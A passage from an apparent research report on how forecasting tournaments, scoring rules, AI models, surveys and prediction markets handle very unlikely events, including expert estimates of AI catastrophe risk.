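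Critics replied that representative quizzes were easier, and that people look less overconfident on easy questions. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed studies with two-choice questions and found that selected and representative samples gave different results even after allowing for difficulty. They also showed that noise can easily produce the pattern the critics relied on. Suppose everyone is 75% confident and gets 75% right in the long run. Some groups will score 80% and others 70% by luck, and sorting them by score makes the low scorers look overconfident.

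*Confidence in judgment* (Harvey, 1997) had already concluded that some overconfidence remains even with representative questions. Question selection therefore probably explains part of the effect, though researchers disagree about how much. The experiments don't provide a figure for rare catastrophes, since no participant had to choose between 1% and 0.01%. But they make it hard to dismiss selection effects as merely theoretical, because researchers spent years arguing over whether the measured overconfidence came from the participants or from the choice of questions.

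### Padding the list with easy questions

Adding back every absurd question would cause the opposite problem. The forecaster with twenty answers had a Brier score of 0.215 and an expected calibration error of 0.05. Suppose the organisers add 1,980 questions about events like an alien landing next week. She gives each one 0.1%, and none of them happens. Her Brier score falls to about 0.002 and her calibration error to about 0.0015, although she has shown no new skill.

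Comparing her with a simple benchmark doesn't solve the problem. On the original twenty questions, half the events happened, so assigning every event the overall rate of 50% would score 0.25, and she beats that by 14%. On the padded list, the overall rate is 0.5% and the same method scores about 0.005. She beats that by 57%, mostly because she gets credit for knowing that an alien landing is less likely than an ordinary political event.

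Forecasters can pad their own records with near-certain questions on platforms where they choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove which questions a forecaster should answer to get a low average Brier score. If the average so far equals p(1 − p), with p no greater than one half, the forecaster should answer only questions whose probability is below p or above 1 − p. For example, an average of 0.16 gives a p of 0.2. A question with a 30% chance of resolving yes has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly, so answering it is expected to worsen the average.

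Dropping or adding near-certain questions doesn't show whether a forecaster's 0.1% should have been 1%. Reporting each range of forecasts separately avoids the misleading average, but the lowest range would still need a very large number of questions to tell those two probabilities apart.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers have a name for a closely related fault. Verification bias arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test looked suspicious. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

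| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But most people with normal scans had no biopsy. If the biopsied patients are typical of others with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer, and so do about 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan then catches about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

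The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. The same condition protects a calibration curve, where only the forecast may affect which questions are kept. When the condition holds, the cancer rate among people with normal scans (5 of 40, or 12.5%) is a fair estimate, as is a point on a filtered calibration curve. Selective biopsy instead distorts the reverse estimate, the share of cancers that the scan caught.

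In forecasting, the equivalent reverse question is how many of the events that happened had very low forecasts. In the example with 1,000 candidates, suppose 32 of the 100 kept events happen, along with 18 of the 900 deleted ones. None of the 32 events on the published list had a forecast as low as 0.5%, but 18 of the 50 in the full pool did. A filtered tournament can therefore have an accurate calibration curve and still badly understate how often events surprise its forecasters.

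The assumption fails when doctors use other information to decide whom to investigate. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, found that verification bias was the most common source of bias in its studies, because laboratories could generally confirm the diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons had removed. According to the review, such studies may make a reassuring molecular test result look less reliable than it is, since many harmless lumps are never removed. The surgeons' selection has the same effect as that of the well-informed curators, who deleted the 1% questions and made the forecaster's 5% look too low.

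Researchers often overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals that found it in 54% of them. Even researchers who recognise it have trouble correcting for it when missed cases are rare. In the scan example, if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found that a published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% with no missed cases, and that one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. They also simulated 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the definitive test. The corrected estimate of overall accuracy was about as precise as one from 100 patients who all had it.

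The correction also uses the number of patients with each scan result, which doctors know because even patients who never had a biopsy have a result on file. Forecasting researchers usually have no forecast for a question that curators rejected, though its outcome often becomes public anyway.

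## Why scoring rules say little about rare events

Suppose curators stop deleting tail questions and put every one of them in the tournament. A forecaster then says 0.1% about an event whose true probability is 1%. She is too low by a factor of ten, but on average this hardly affects her Brier score. If p is the true probability and f is the forecast, her expected penalty exceeds that of someone who said p by:

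Excess Brier score = (p − f)²

This comes to 0.009², or 0.000081. A forecaster who said 50.9% about a fair coin toss would lose just as much.

The log score is more sensitive to her mistake because it depends on ratios of probabilities:

Excess log score = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Under the log score, the same figures give an average excess penalty of about 0.014, or 0.020 bits with logarithms to base 2. A forecaster would lose about as much by giving a 58% chance of heads on a fair coin toss. The gap between the Brier and log scores comes from the rare occasions when the event happens. On those occasions, saying 0.1% instead of 1% adds 2.3 to the log penalty but only 0.018 to the Brier penalty.

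### One event can decide a ranking

The log score's heavier penalty changes the margin between two forecasters, but it doesn't give more evidence about which one is better. Take 100 independent questions, each about an event with a 1% chance. One forecaster says 1% every time and another says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0.1% wins under both scores. If any of them happens, she loses under both.

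In a tournament that also has ordinary questions, the difference in log score on one tail event can outweigh the differences on all the others. A forecaster who says 35% about events with a 30% chance loses about 0.0056 per question, on average, to someone who says 30%. If a tail event happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% loses 2.3 to someone who said 1%, which would erase an advantage gained over about 400 ordinary questions. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* similarly warns forecasters that raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if it is right and loses 2.3 if it is wrong.

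Tail questions therefore barely affect a ranking based on the Brier score, while under the log score a single surprise can overturn it.

### Caps on extreme probabilities

If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, the log penalty is infinite, and her average penalty stays infinite however well she forecasts later. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. It also rescales the log score so that higher is better, a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast would score 100. With these limits, scores on a yes-or-no question range from −897 to 99.9.

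The cap also removes information. A forecaster who thinks an event has a one in ten thousand chance must enter 0.1%, and so must one who thinks the chance is one in a million. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of 10,000 events has a one in ten thousand chance. On average one of them happens, but her recorded forecasts imply ten. Her reliability diagram therefore shows her overestimating the risk tenfold, even if no curator has deleted anything. An analyst who knows about the cap can read 0.1% as "0.1% or less", but can't recover the probability she had in mind.

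Questions about quantities have a similar limit. Metaculus sets a range for the answer, and if the outcome falls above that range, the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome above it. Two forecasters who gave the same probability get the same score, even if one expected an outcome just above the range and the other expected one a thousand times larger.

### When nothing happens

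Most sets of tail questions will end with few events or none. If each of n independent events has probability p, the chance that none happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest probability that is still compatible with the silence at the usual 95% level:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 questions without an event, the average true probability could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out an average of 1% takes about 300 such questions, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even in ForecastBench-Sim, where researchers replayed each simulated game 1,000 times, an event that never occurred could have a probability of up to 0.3%.

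Forecasts about AI catastrophes are often lower than that. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers from May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is at most a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

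| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 0.08% probability is below the lowest that Metaculus accepts. To show from outcomes alone that the probability is no higher than this, researchers would need about 3,750 independent questions of equal risk, with no event in any of them. If each question covered a separate five-year period, that would take 18,750 years. Even if the true probability were 0.08%, researchers would be lucky to see no events, because 3,750 questions would produce three on average.

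Asking about the same disaster in many ways would not help, because one global catastrophe could settle a hundred questions about deaths in a hundred countries at once. The forecasts in the table are also conditional, so nobody will be able to score the 0.08% if AI progress is rapid.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes risk as roughly five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That matches the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the figure for 2030 rises more than twelvefold. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, a forecast of 0.08% will get a Brier score of 0.00000064 and a forecast of 1% will get 0.0001. Both scores round to zero at three decimal places.

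The panel also forecast a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Events will probably provide some evidence about how accurate those forecasts are. But accuracy there would support the 0.08% forecast only if skill at judging industrial-scale accidents carries over to judging the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, and that assumption would need evidence too.

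### Scoring only the disasters

If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Because of it, looking only at disasters that happened and checking who predicted them doesn't get around the shortage of events.

Public forecasters can have strong incentives to exaggerate rare risks. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015, and the official's sentence was reduced to two years. A seismologist who remembers that case has a strong reason to overstate the next risk. Economists have a similar incentive. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* points out that a prediction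 of financial crisis goes unnoticed while the economy is doing well, but brings television interviews and book sales if the crisis comes.

Giving disasters extra weight causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose evaluators multiply the penalty by w whenever the event happens and leave the other penalties alone. For a yes-or-no question, the general formula that Lerch and colleagues give implies that the best forecast is no longer p but:

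Best forecast = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If the true probability of a disaster is 1% and evaluators count disasters 100 times as heavily as other outcomes, a forecaster gets the best expected score by saying about 50%. If they ignore every case without a disaster, she gets the best score by saying 100%.

A score can emphasise extremes without this fault. For a quantity such as rainfall, a forecaster gives the probability of exceeding each possible threshold, and evaluators can add up the Brier scores for the high thresholds only. The total still includes every day, wet or dry, so a forecaster who always predicts floods scores badly on the dry days. When Lerch and colleagues tested this on simulated forecasts, the "extremist", who always forecast far too high, scored 0.575, and the forecaster with the best information scored 0.018 (lower is better).

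However, a third forecaster, who gave the same long-run distribution every time, scored 0.019. With all thresholds included, she had scored 0.57 against the well-informed forecaster's 0.46, a much wider gap. Concentrating on the extremes exposed the wild exaggeration but made real skill hard to see. Weighting changes which errors count but doesn't add extreme events to the data. In several further simulations, statistical tests based on weighted scores were no better at identifying the right forecast than tests based on the ordinary log score.

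### A limit that more data does not remove

With enough questions, the Brier and log scores would distinguish a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%. The problem is deeper for forecasts of how large a disaster could be. Such a forecast is a whole distribution, whose tail covers the extreme values. In a heavy tail, the probability falls slowly as the values grow, so enormous disasters remain possible.

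A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish tails. For any true distribution and any margin, however small, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score within that margin of the best possible, as long as the set of possible forecasts includes one with a heavier tail than the truth.

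The proof mixes a tiny amount of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. Suppose losses from some accident average $1 billion and follow an exponential distribution, whose tail falls quickly. A forecaster predicts this distribution but adds a one-in-a-million chance that the loss instead follows one in which the probability of exceeding x billion dollars is 1/(1 + x)². Her expected log score worsens by at most about 0.000001, but she overestimates the probability of a loss above $50 billion by a factor of about two trillion.

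By shrinking the heavy-tailed portion added to her forecast, a forecaster can bring her score as close to perfect as she likes. The forecast's tail still falls just as slowly, because the heavy-tailed portion always dominates far enough out. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that asking directly for a measure of tail heaviness fails, because no scoring function makes the true value the unique best answer.

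The theorem is limited in two ways. Its proof constructs forecasts that exaggerate the tail, whereas people who worry about catastrophes mostly fear forecasts that understate it. It also concerns how the tail behaves at its far end. Brehmer and Strokorb note that practical quantities such as a high quantile, for example the loss that a company exceeds one year in a hundred, are easier to score. But a forecaster's good average score still doesn't guarantee that her forecasts of the tail are accurate. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a machine-learning paper, repeats this warning and adds that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

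### Checking the tail on its own

Allen and colleagues show that combining several scoring rules doesn't escape the theorem, and propose checking the calibration of the tail separately. The check has two parts. An analyst picks a high threshold and counts how often outcomes exceeded it, then divides by the number that the forecasts implied:

Occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above the threshold / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it

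A ratio well above 1 means that the forecasts understated the frequency of extremes. The analyst then checks whether the outcomes above the threshold exceeded it by as much as the forecasts implied. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster can be right about how often floods occur but wrong about how deep they are.

Allen and colleagues compared two statistical methods for correcting raw rainfall forecasts, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and measurements from 112 weather stations in central Europe. One method used a distribution designed for extremes. The other was about 1% better on a standard overall score, but its tails were too light, and it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. Anyone who chose by that score would have picked the method that was worse at forecasting extreme rainfall.

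The check needs full distributions, a threshold high enough to isolate the tail, and enough cases above it. The highest threshold for rainfall was 15 millimetres in a day, roughly the 99.5th percentile, which would leave about 400 cases. The better method passed the test of severity at 15 millimetres but failed it at 5. The tests also treat all the cases as independent, although one storm can soak many stations on the same day.

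There is far less data than that on global catastrophes. LEAP's single forecast of 0.08% would have an occurrence ratio of zero if the catastrophe didn't happen and 1,250 if it did.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Philip Tetlock, who led the superforecasting research, and Nassim Taleb wrote *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) together. They distinguished yes-or-no bets, which they called "binaries", from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff varies with the size of the outcome. They wrote that most real exposures are vanilla and that binaries capture them poorly. They have since disagreed about what this implies for forecasting tournaments.

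Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that a good record on binaries can be useless, or even misleading, as a guide to losses. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to a disaster with at least a million deaths. Multiplying the two gives 10,000 expected deaths. This is roughly right if disasters rarely go far beyond the threshold. But if they follow a power law, in which the probability of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α), the correct figure is larger by a factor of:

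α / (α − 1)

For the pattern in which 20% of people own 80% of the land, α is about 1.16 and the factor is about 7, so the expected death toll is over 70,000. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, and Taleb maintains that α is that low for wars and pandemics.

The probability and the expected loss can even move in opposite directions. In one of Taleb's examples, the average outcome stays fixed while the spread parameter σ doubles from 1 to 2. The chance of an outcome above the average falls from 31% to 16%, but the contribution of those outcomes to the average rises from 69% to 84%, which a forecaster who tracked only the probability would miss.

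Taleb also describes how Morgan Stanley bet on a property "collapse" in 2007. Its position would gain from a mild decline and lose heavily in a severe one. A forecasting tournament would have given the bank credit for predicting a fall in prices, whether or not its position made money.

The "masquerade" charge comes from a footnote in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), a paper about COVID-19. Taleb and his coauthors recommend replacing tournaments with extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of a tail from the largest observations and extrapolates beyond them. Their example is the Netherlands, which designs its dykes for extreme sea levels, including some higher than any on record. They concede that the probability of passing a threshold can be forecast even when the average loss can't, that the Brier score suits such forecasts,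 and that some risk claims are "frivolous". They limit their call for precaution to systemic risks that multiply, as an epidemic does.

Tetlock and colleagues focused on the word "frivolous". If some claims deserve to be ignored, someone has to decide which, and they argue that this requires a judgement of probability, even an unstated one. Without that judgement, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. In this report's terms, the person who sets aside frivolous claims is applying a plausibility filter, and Tetlock and colleagues want to know how good that person's judgement is.

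Tetlock and colleagues offer hypothetical curves, loosely based on tournament results, to show the possible value of better judgement. To catch half of the real threats, superforecasters would also flag 16% of the harmless ones, while ordinary forecasters would flag 31%. If 100 of 10,000 proposed threats were real, superforecasters would raise about 1,600 false alarms and ordinary forecasters about 3,100. But for someone who insisted on catching 99% of the real threats, the rates would be 90% and 96%, so skill would make little difference. The curves also describe events with probabilities between 10% and 90%, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that superforecasters' advantage may disappear for rarer ones. They also accept that assessing tail risks requires different scores and forecasts of whole distributions.

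Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reject the compromise in *The Probability Conflation*. They deny that the two approaches are complementary and say that the 2013 paper argued the opposite. They say the language of false positives is useful in medicine but not in insurance, where the shape of the whole distribution matters. They also ask for proof that refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

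If losses follow a power law with tail exponent α, the loss exceeded with probability P is proportional to P^(−1/α). When α is 0.5, the loss with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded is 100 times the loss with a 1% chance. A forecaster who mistakes one of these probabilities for the other worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.000081, but her estimate of the loss is wrong by a factor of 100.

This is a strong objection to using tournament scores to measure preparedness for wars or pandemics, whose death tolls range from hundreds to many millions. It applies less to LEAP's question. The immediate death toll of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity could be at most ten times higher, so the probability carries much of the information a planner needs. But nobody can check that probability. Extreme value theory is little help because it needs a record of past extremes, and no AI catastrophe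 on that scale has happened. Any estimate of the shape of that tail would depend on expert judgement, as the 0.08% does.

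## How people, markets and models judge rare events when asked

Researchers can test how well AI models, traders and ordinary people judge unlikely events less extreme than an AI catastrophe, either by collecting thousands of such events or by rerunning a simulated world. The results show in which direction these judgements tend to err, and therefore what kind of error a plausibility filter could hide.

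### Disasters in a simulated city

Lee and colleagues ran their largest test of rare events in Micropolis, the open-source release of the 1989 city-building game SimCity. They let 15 of the game's built-in cities run without a player, with random disasters switched on, and paused each at game years 20 and 30. As with their FreeCiv games, they replayed the game 1,000 times from each of these 30 points to find the true probabilities.

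The same 24 AI models read a report on each city that included the city's history and a log of past disasters. They answered 25 yes-or-no questions for each of four periods, ending three to ten game years later. Some questions were about disasters such as plane crashes, and others were about ordinary changes such as whether the population would reach a new high. Of the 3,000 questions, 940 had a true probability above zero and no higher than 5%.

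On these 940 tail questions, the true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the 24 models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models tended to overestimate less (rank correlation −0.68 between a model's average forecast and its score on a general capability index).

The table compares some of the models with two simple rules. The penalty is the excess log score in bits.

| Forecaster | Average excess penalty on tail questions |
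|---|---|
| Someone who always says 5% | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.5, the best model | 0.048 |
| Average true probability of the same question in the other cities | 0.124 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, the worst model | 0.599 |

No model beat a constant forecast of 5%, but the comparison is unfair to the models. A forecaster would choose 5% every time only if she knew that Lee and colleagues had limited the set to questions at 5% or below. Using the average from other cities doesn't depend on knowing that, and 16 of the 24 models beat it.

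The prompt also stated that forecasts would be graded with the Brier score, which barely penalises a forecast of 5% for a 1.5% event. Lee and colleagues instead graded the tail questions with the log score, and did not test whether stating this in the prompt would have changed the forecasts.

### How much of the exaggeration comes from the test

Some of the exaggeration comes from choosing questions by their true probability. Suppose an event looks 10% likely from the report, but details found only in the saved game make it 1% likely in one city and 19% likely in another. A sensible forecaster says 10% both times, but only the 1% case enters the tail set.

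In FreeCiv, the models' forecasts averaged 21% on tail questions whose true probabilities averaged 2%. The same kinds of question had an average true probability of 17% in the other games, so a forecaster who relied on that average would have exaggerated almost as much as the models did. Only nine models beat that forecaster in FreeCiv. The Micropolis result is therefore better evidence that models can use a report to recognise rare events, even though they still overestimated the probabilities.

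Lee and colleagues also left out the 826 Micropolis questions whose events never happened in any replay. This slightly overstates the true probabilities of the rarest events that remain. An event with a one-in-5,000 chance enters the set only if it happens at least once in 1,000 replays, and its probability is then counted as at least one in 1,000.

The models' forecasts were less exaggerated when they answered more questions at once. Lee and colleagues gave eight models the questions for five cities in batches of different sizes. Forecasts on tail questions were too high by an average of 15.1 percentage points with one question per prompt, 9.6 points with four, and 7.2 points with 50.

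Some of the difference may have come from an example answer in the instructions, which used the number 0.65. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the questions it received singly, but to only 1.9% of those it received in pairs. When Lee and colleagues removed every answer of 0.65, the models still did worse on single questions.

Larger batches also improved the tail scores in FreeCiv, but they moved mid-range forecasts further from the truth on average. On 231 mid-range questions that appeared in both runs, the average forecast fell from 42% to 33%, while the truth averaged 49%. The models seem to have lowered their forecasts in general, which improves scores on rare events whether or not a model can recognise them. The two runs were on different days and partly on different servers, so batch size may not explain the whole change.

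When Lee and colleagues asked for quantities instead of yes-or-no forecasts, the models made the opposite mistake and set their numbers too low. In FreeCiv, the models had to give a number that the outcome had only a 25% chance of exceeding, but at the longest horizon, 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded it 55.8% of the time. The same happened with real measles records from US states between 1928 and 1962, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the models' numbers 82.3% of the time, averaged over 28 models.

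An outcome with a 25% chance is not extreme, but the models' wider ranges were also too narrow. In FreeCiv, ranges that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. These models might give a health official too high a probability that a particular disaster will happen, but underestimate how bad an outbreak could become.

### Percentages and odds

People's estimates of very unlikely events also depend on how researchers ask for them. As part of its work on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed several hundred members of the public. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

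The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first figure is 750,000 times lower than 5%.

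The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from asking for odds. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up that suggests the examples mattered. When his team removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. Karger isn't sure whether these people are badly calibrated or only wanted to say that the risk is very low.

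Karger also reports that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, she called herself an optimist and said about 15%.

Examples can also correct an estimate that is too low. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000, close to the one in 50,000 that Karger remembered as the right answer. This is a single case, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether examples help on average. A larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, was comparing ways of asking about events whose true frequency is known. After a few hundred participants, people were answering more accurately with some formats than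 with others. As of that interview, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, who may be harder to sway.

Whether a curator thinks in percentages or odds could decide whether a question survives a plausibility filter. A curator who thought like the median respondent would have put the probability of extinction at exactly 5%, FutureSearch's lower limit, when using percentages, and far below that limit when using odds.

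### Contracts that cost a few cents

In many betting markets, people lose more on outsiders than on favourites, even though having their own money at stake might make them more careful. This pattern is called the favourite–longshot bias. If buyers pay 5 cents for contracts that pay $1 when an event happens, and they lose money on average, the events happen less than 5% of the time and the price overstates the risk.

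In a sample of more than 300,000 prices from Kalshi, a US prediction market, buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At that rate of loss, events priced at 5 cents would happen about 2% of the time.

The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what purchases below 10 cents would have earned if held to the end, and averaged the results in three ways.

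| What counts equally | Return on purchases below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% |
| Every contract | −6.3% |
| Every group of related contracts | +4.1% |

Polymarket groups related contracts, such as one for each candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. Counting every contract separately gives more weight to groups with many contracts, which tended to have worse returns on longshots. The groups that attracted the most money on longshots also did worse. The 19.3% loss is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero.

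By the last measure, traders slightly underestimated unlikely events. A benchmark that took every contract in a group and one that gave each group equal weight could therefore show opposite biases from the same prices and outcomes. Results also varied by subject, with bets on longshots losing money in politics and cryptocurrency but making money in sports.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found similar variety across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le measured how far prices had to move to match the observed frequencies, by multiplying the log-odds of each price by a slope b:

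log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price

A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The slope was 1.83 for Kalshi's political contracts with a week to a month left, and 0.69 for weather contracts in their last hour. If a is zero, a 10-cent political contract corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%, and a 10-cent weather contract to about 18%.

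Le dropped all trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents because a one-cent change has an outsized effect on log-odds at those prices. This is reasonable for fitting a curve, but it removes most of the prices that matter for tail questions, and a slope fitted to the middle of the range may not hold at 1 cent.

*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examines contracts on the day's highest temperature. Longshots were overpriced mainly when the outcome was still far off. In the last 1 to 12 hours, favourites were overpriced instead, by nearly ten times as much. Traders who overpay for a favourite are underestimating the chance of a less likely outcome.

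Low prices can also mislead when bets are combined. A parlay pays only if several bets all win, so its probability is usually small even when each part is quite likely. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) compared the prices of Kalshi parlays that combined different sports matches with the product of their parts' prices. The parlays cost more than the product, and the gap grew with the number of parts, even when the individual prices were almost perfectly calibrated. Moshrefi attributes the gap to a markup added when the parlays are priced, so it need not mean that anyone misjudged the odds.

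### Money locked up until the deadline

A prediction market's price can stay well above zero even if every trader is sure the event won't happen. In 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, report that the "no" side traded at around 96 cents for months. One "yes" and one "no" together pay $1, so "yes" cost about 4 cents.

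Someone who was certain of "no" could spend $1,000 and make about 4.2%, but only by leaving the money on the platform for most of a year. She could earn a similar return elsewhere with less trouble, so she had little reason to buy more and push the price of "yes" down. Gebele and Matthes write the price of a contract as:

Price = probability of a payout × D

D is the value today of a dollar that arrives when the contract settles. It is below 1 because traders give up other uses of the money and bear some risk that the platform fails. If D is 0.96 and the event has probability p, "no" costs 0.96 × (1 − p) dollars and "yes" costs $1 minus that amount. "Yes" then costs 4 cents for an impossible event, 4.1 cents for an event with a 0.1% chance, and just under 5 cents for one with a 1% chance. Reading these prices as probabilities would hide the tenfold difference in risk between the last two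 events.

The problem is worse for longer deadlines. If traders want a return of 4% a year and the platform pays no interest, a $1 contract on an impossible event with a ten-year deadline would trade at about 32 cents. Many questions about catastrophes have deadlines at least that long. Platforms can reduce the effect by paying interest, as Kalshi does on collateral and Polymarket does for some long-running contracts.

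Gebele and Matthes estimated D from contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. Near-certain contracts seemed more underpriced the longer they had left to run, and adjusting for D removed 48% to 88% of this pattern. To isolate the cost of waiting, they excluded markets whose prices later reversed sharply. This also removed surprise events, so their sample can't be used to check how often near-impossible events happen.

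Locked-up money doesn't explain all the losses on cheap contracts. The Kalshi prices came from the last ten days before each market closed, and interest at 4% a year comes to only about a tenth of a cent per dollar over ten days. On Polymarket, traders can free some of their money early in certain groups of contracts. In those groups, Gebele and Matthes found smaller discounts on near-certain contracts, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on longshots were no smaller.

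### Events that people called impossible

The models and the Kalshi traders mostly overestimated the chances of unlikely events, but political experts have underestimated them. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on forecasts that 284 experts made over about two decades. About 15% of the events they said had no chance of happening did happen. Some of the experts may have used "no chance" loosely, but even if they meant 5%, the events happened three times as often as they expected.

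Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found a similar error in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two causes of death is more common, and stated the odds that they were right. They were wrong roughly 12% to 19% of the time when they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, and roughly 4% to 10% of the time when they gave odds of 1,000,000 to 1.

Yet *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites that same 1977 paper as evidence that people overestimate rare events. The same person can make both errors, because the direction of the error depends on how researchers sort the answers. For example, a forecaster might judge 1,000 events with a true probability of 1% and 1,000 with a true probability of 20%, and mistake a tenth of each group for the other.

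- On the events whose true probability is 1%, her forecasts average 2.9%, so she seems to overestimate them.
- Of the events that she puts at 1%, 2.9% happen, so she seems to underestimate them.

Lee and colleagues grouped answers by true probability, which favours the first result, while Tetlock and Fischhoff's team grouped them by the probability people stated, which favours the second. The Kalshi figures are also grouped by the stated number, the price, but still show exaggeration, so grouping doesn't explain every disagreement. Errors in the tail go in both directions, and the direction researchers find depends on whom they ask, how they ask and how they group the answers.

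Curators don't know the true probability of events, so they delete the ones that seem unlikely to them. The experts' record is therefore a better guide to what a plausibility filter removes than the models' results in Micropolis. If the forecaster above, as a curator, deleted every event she gave a 1% chance, she would expect ten of the deleted events to happen, but about 29 would.

Her error would be much smaller if most of the proposed events were far-fetched. With 10,000 events at 1% and still only 1,000 at 20%, she would delete 9,100 events, and about 1.2% of them would happen. However, 100 of the deleted events would each have had a 20% chance of happening. Tetlock's experts mostly chose among three possible outcomes, such as whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same, which meant few of their options were absurd. Their 15% is therefore probably much too high for a list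 of proposed catastrophes.

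## AI developments that forecasters had rated unlikely

AI progress is one of the few subjects on which skilled forecasters gave specific events low probabilities and several of those events then happened within three years. Much of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022.

The participants first forecast alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Superforecasters and subject experts next debated online in separate groups. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts after more debate. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030.

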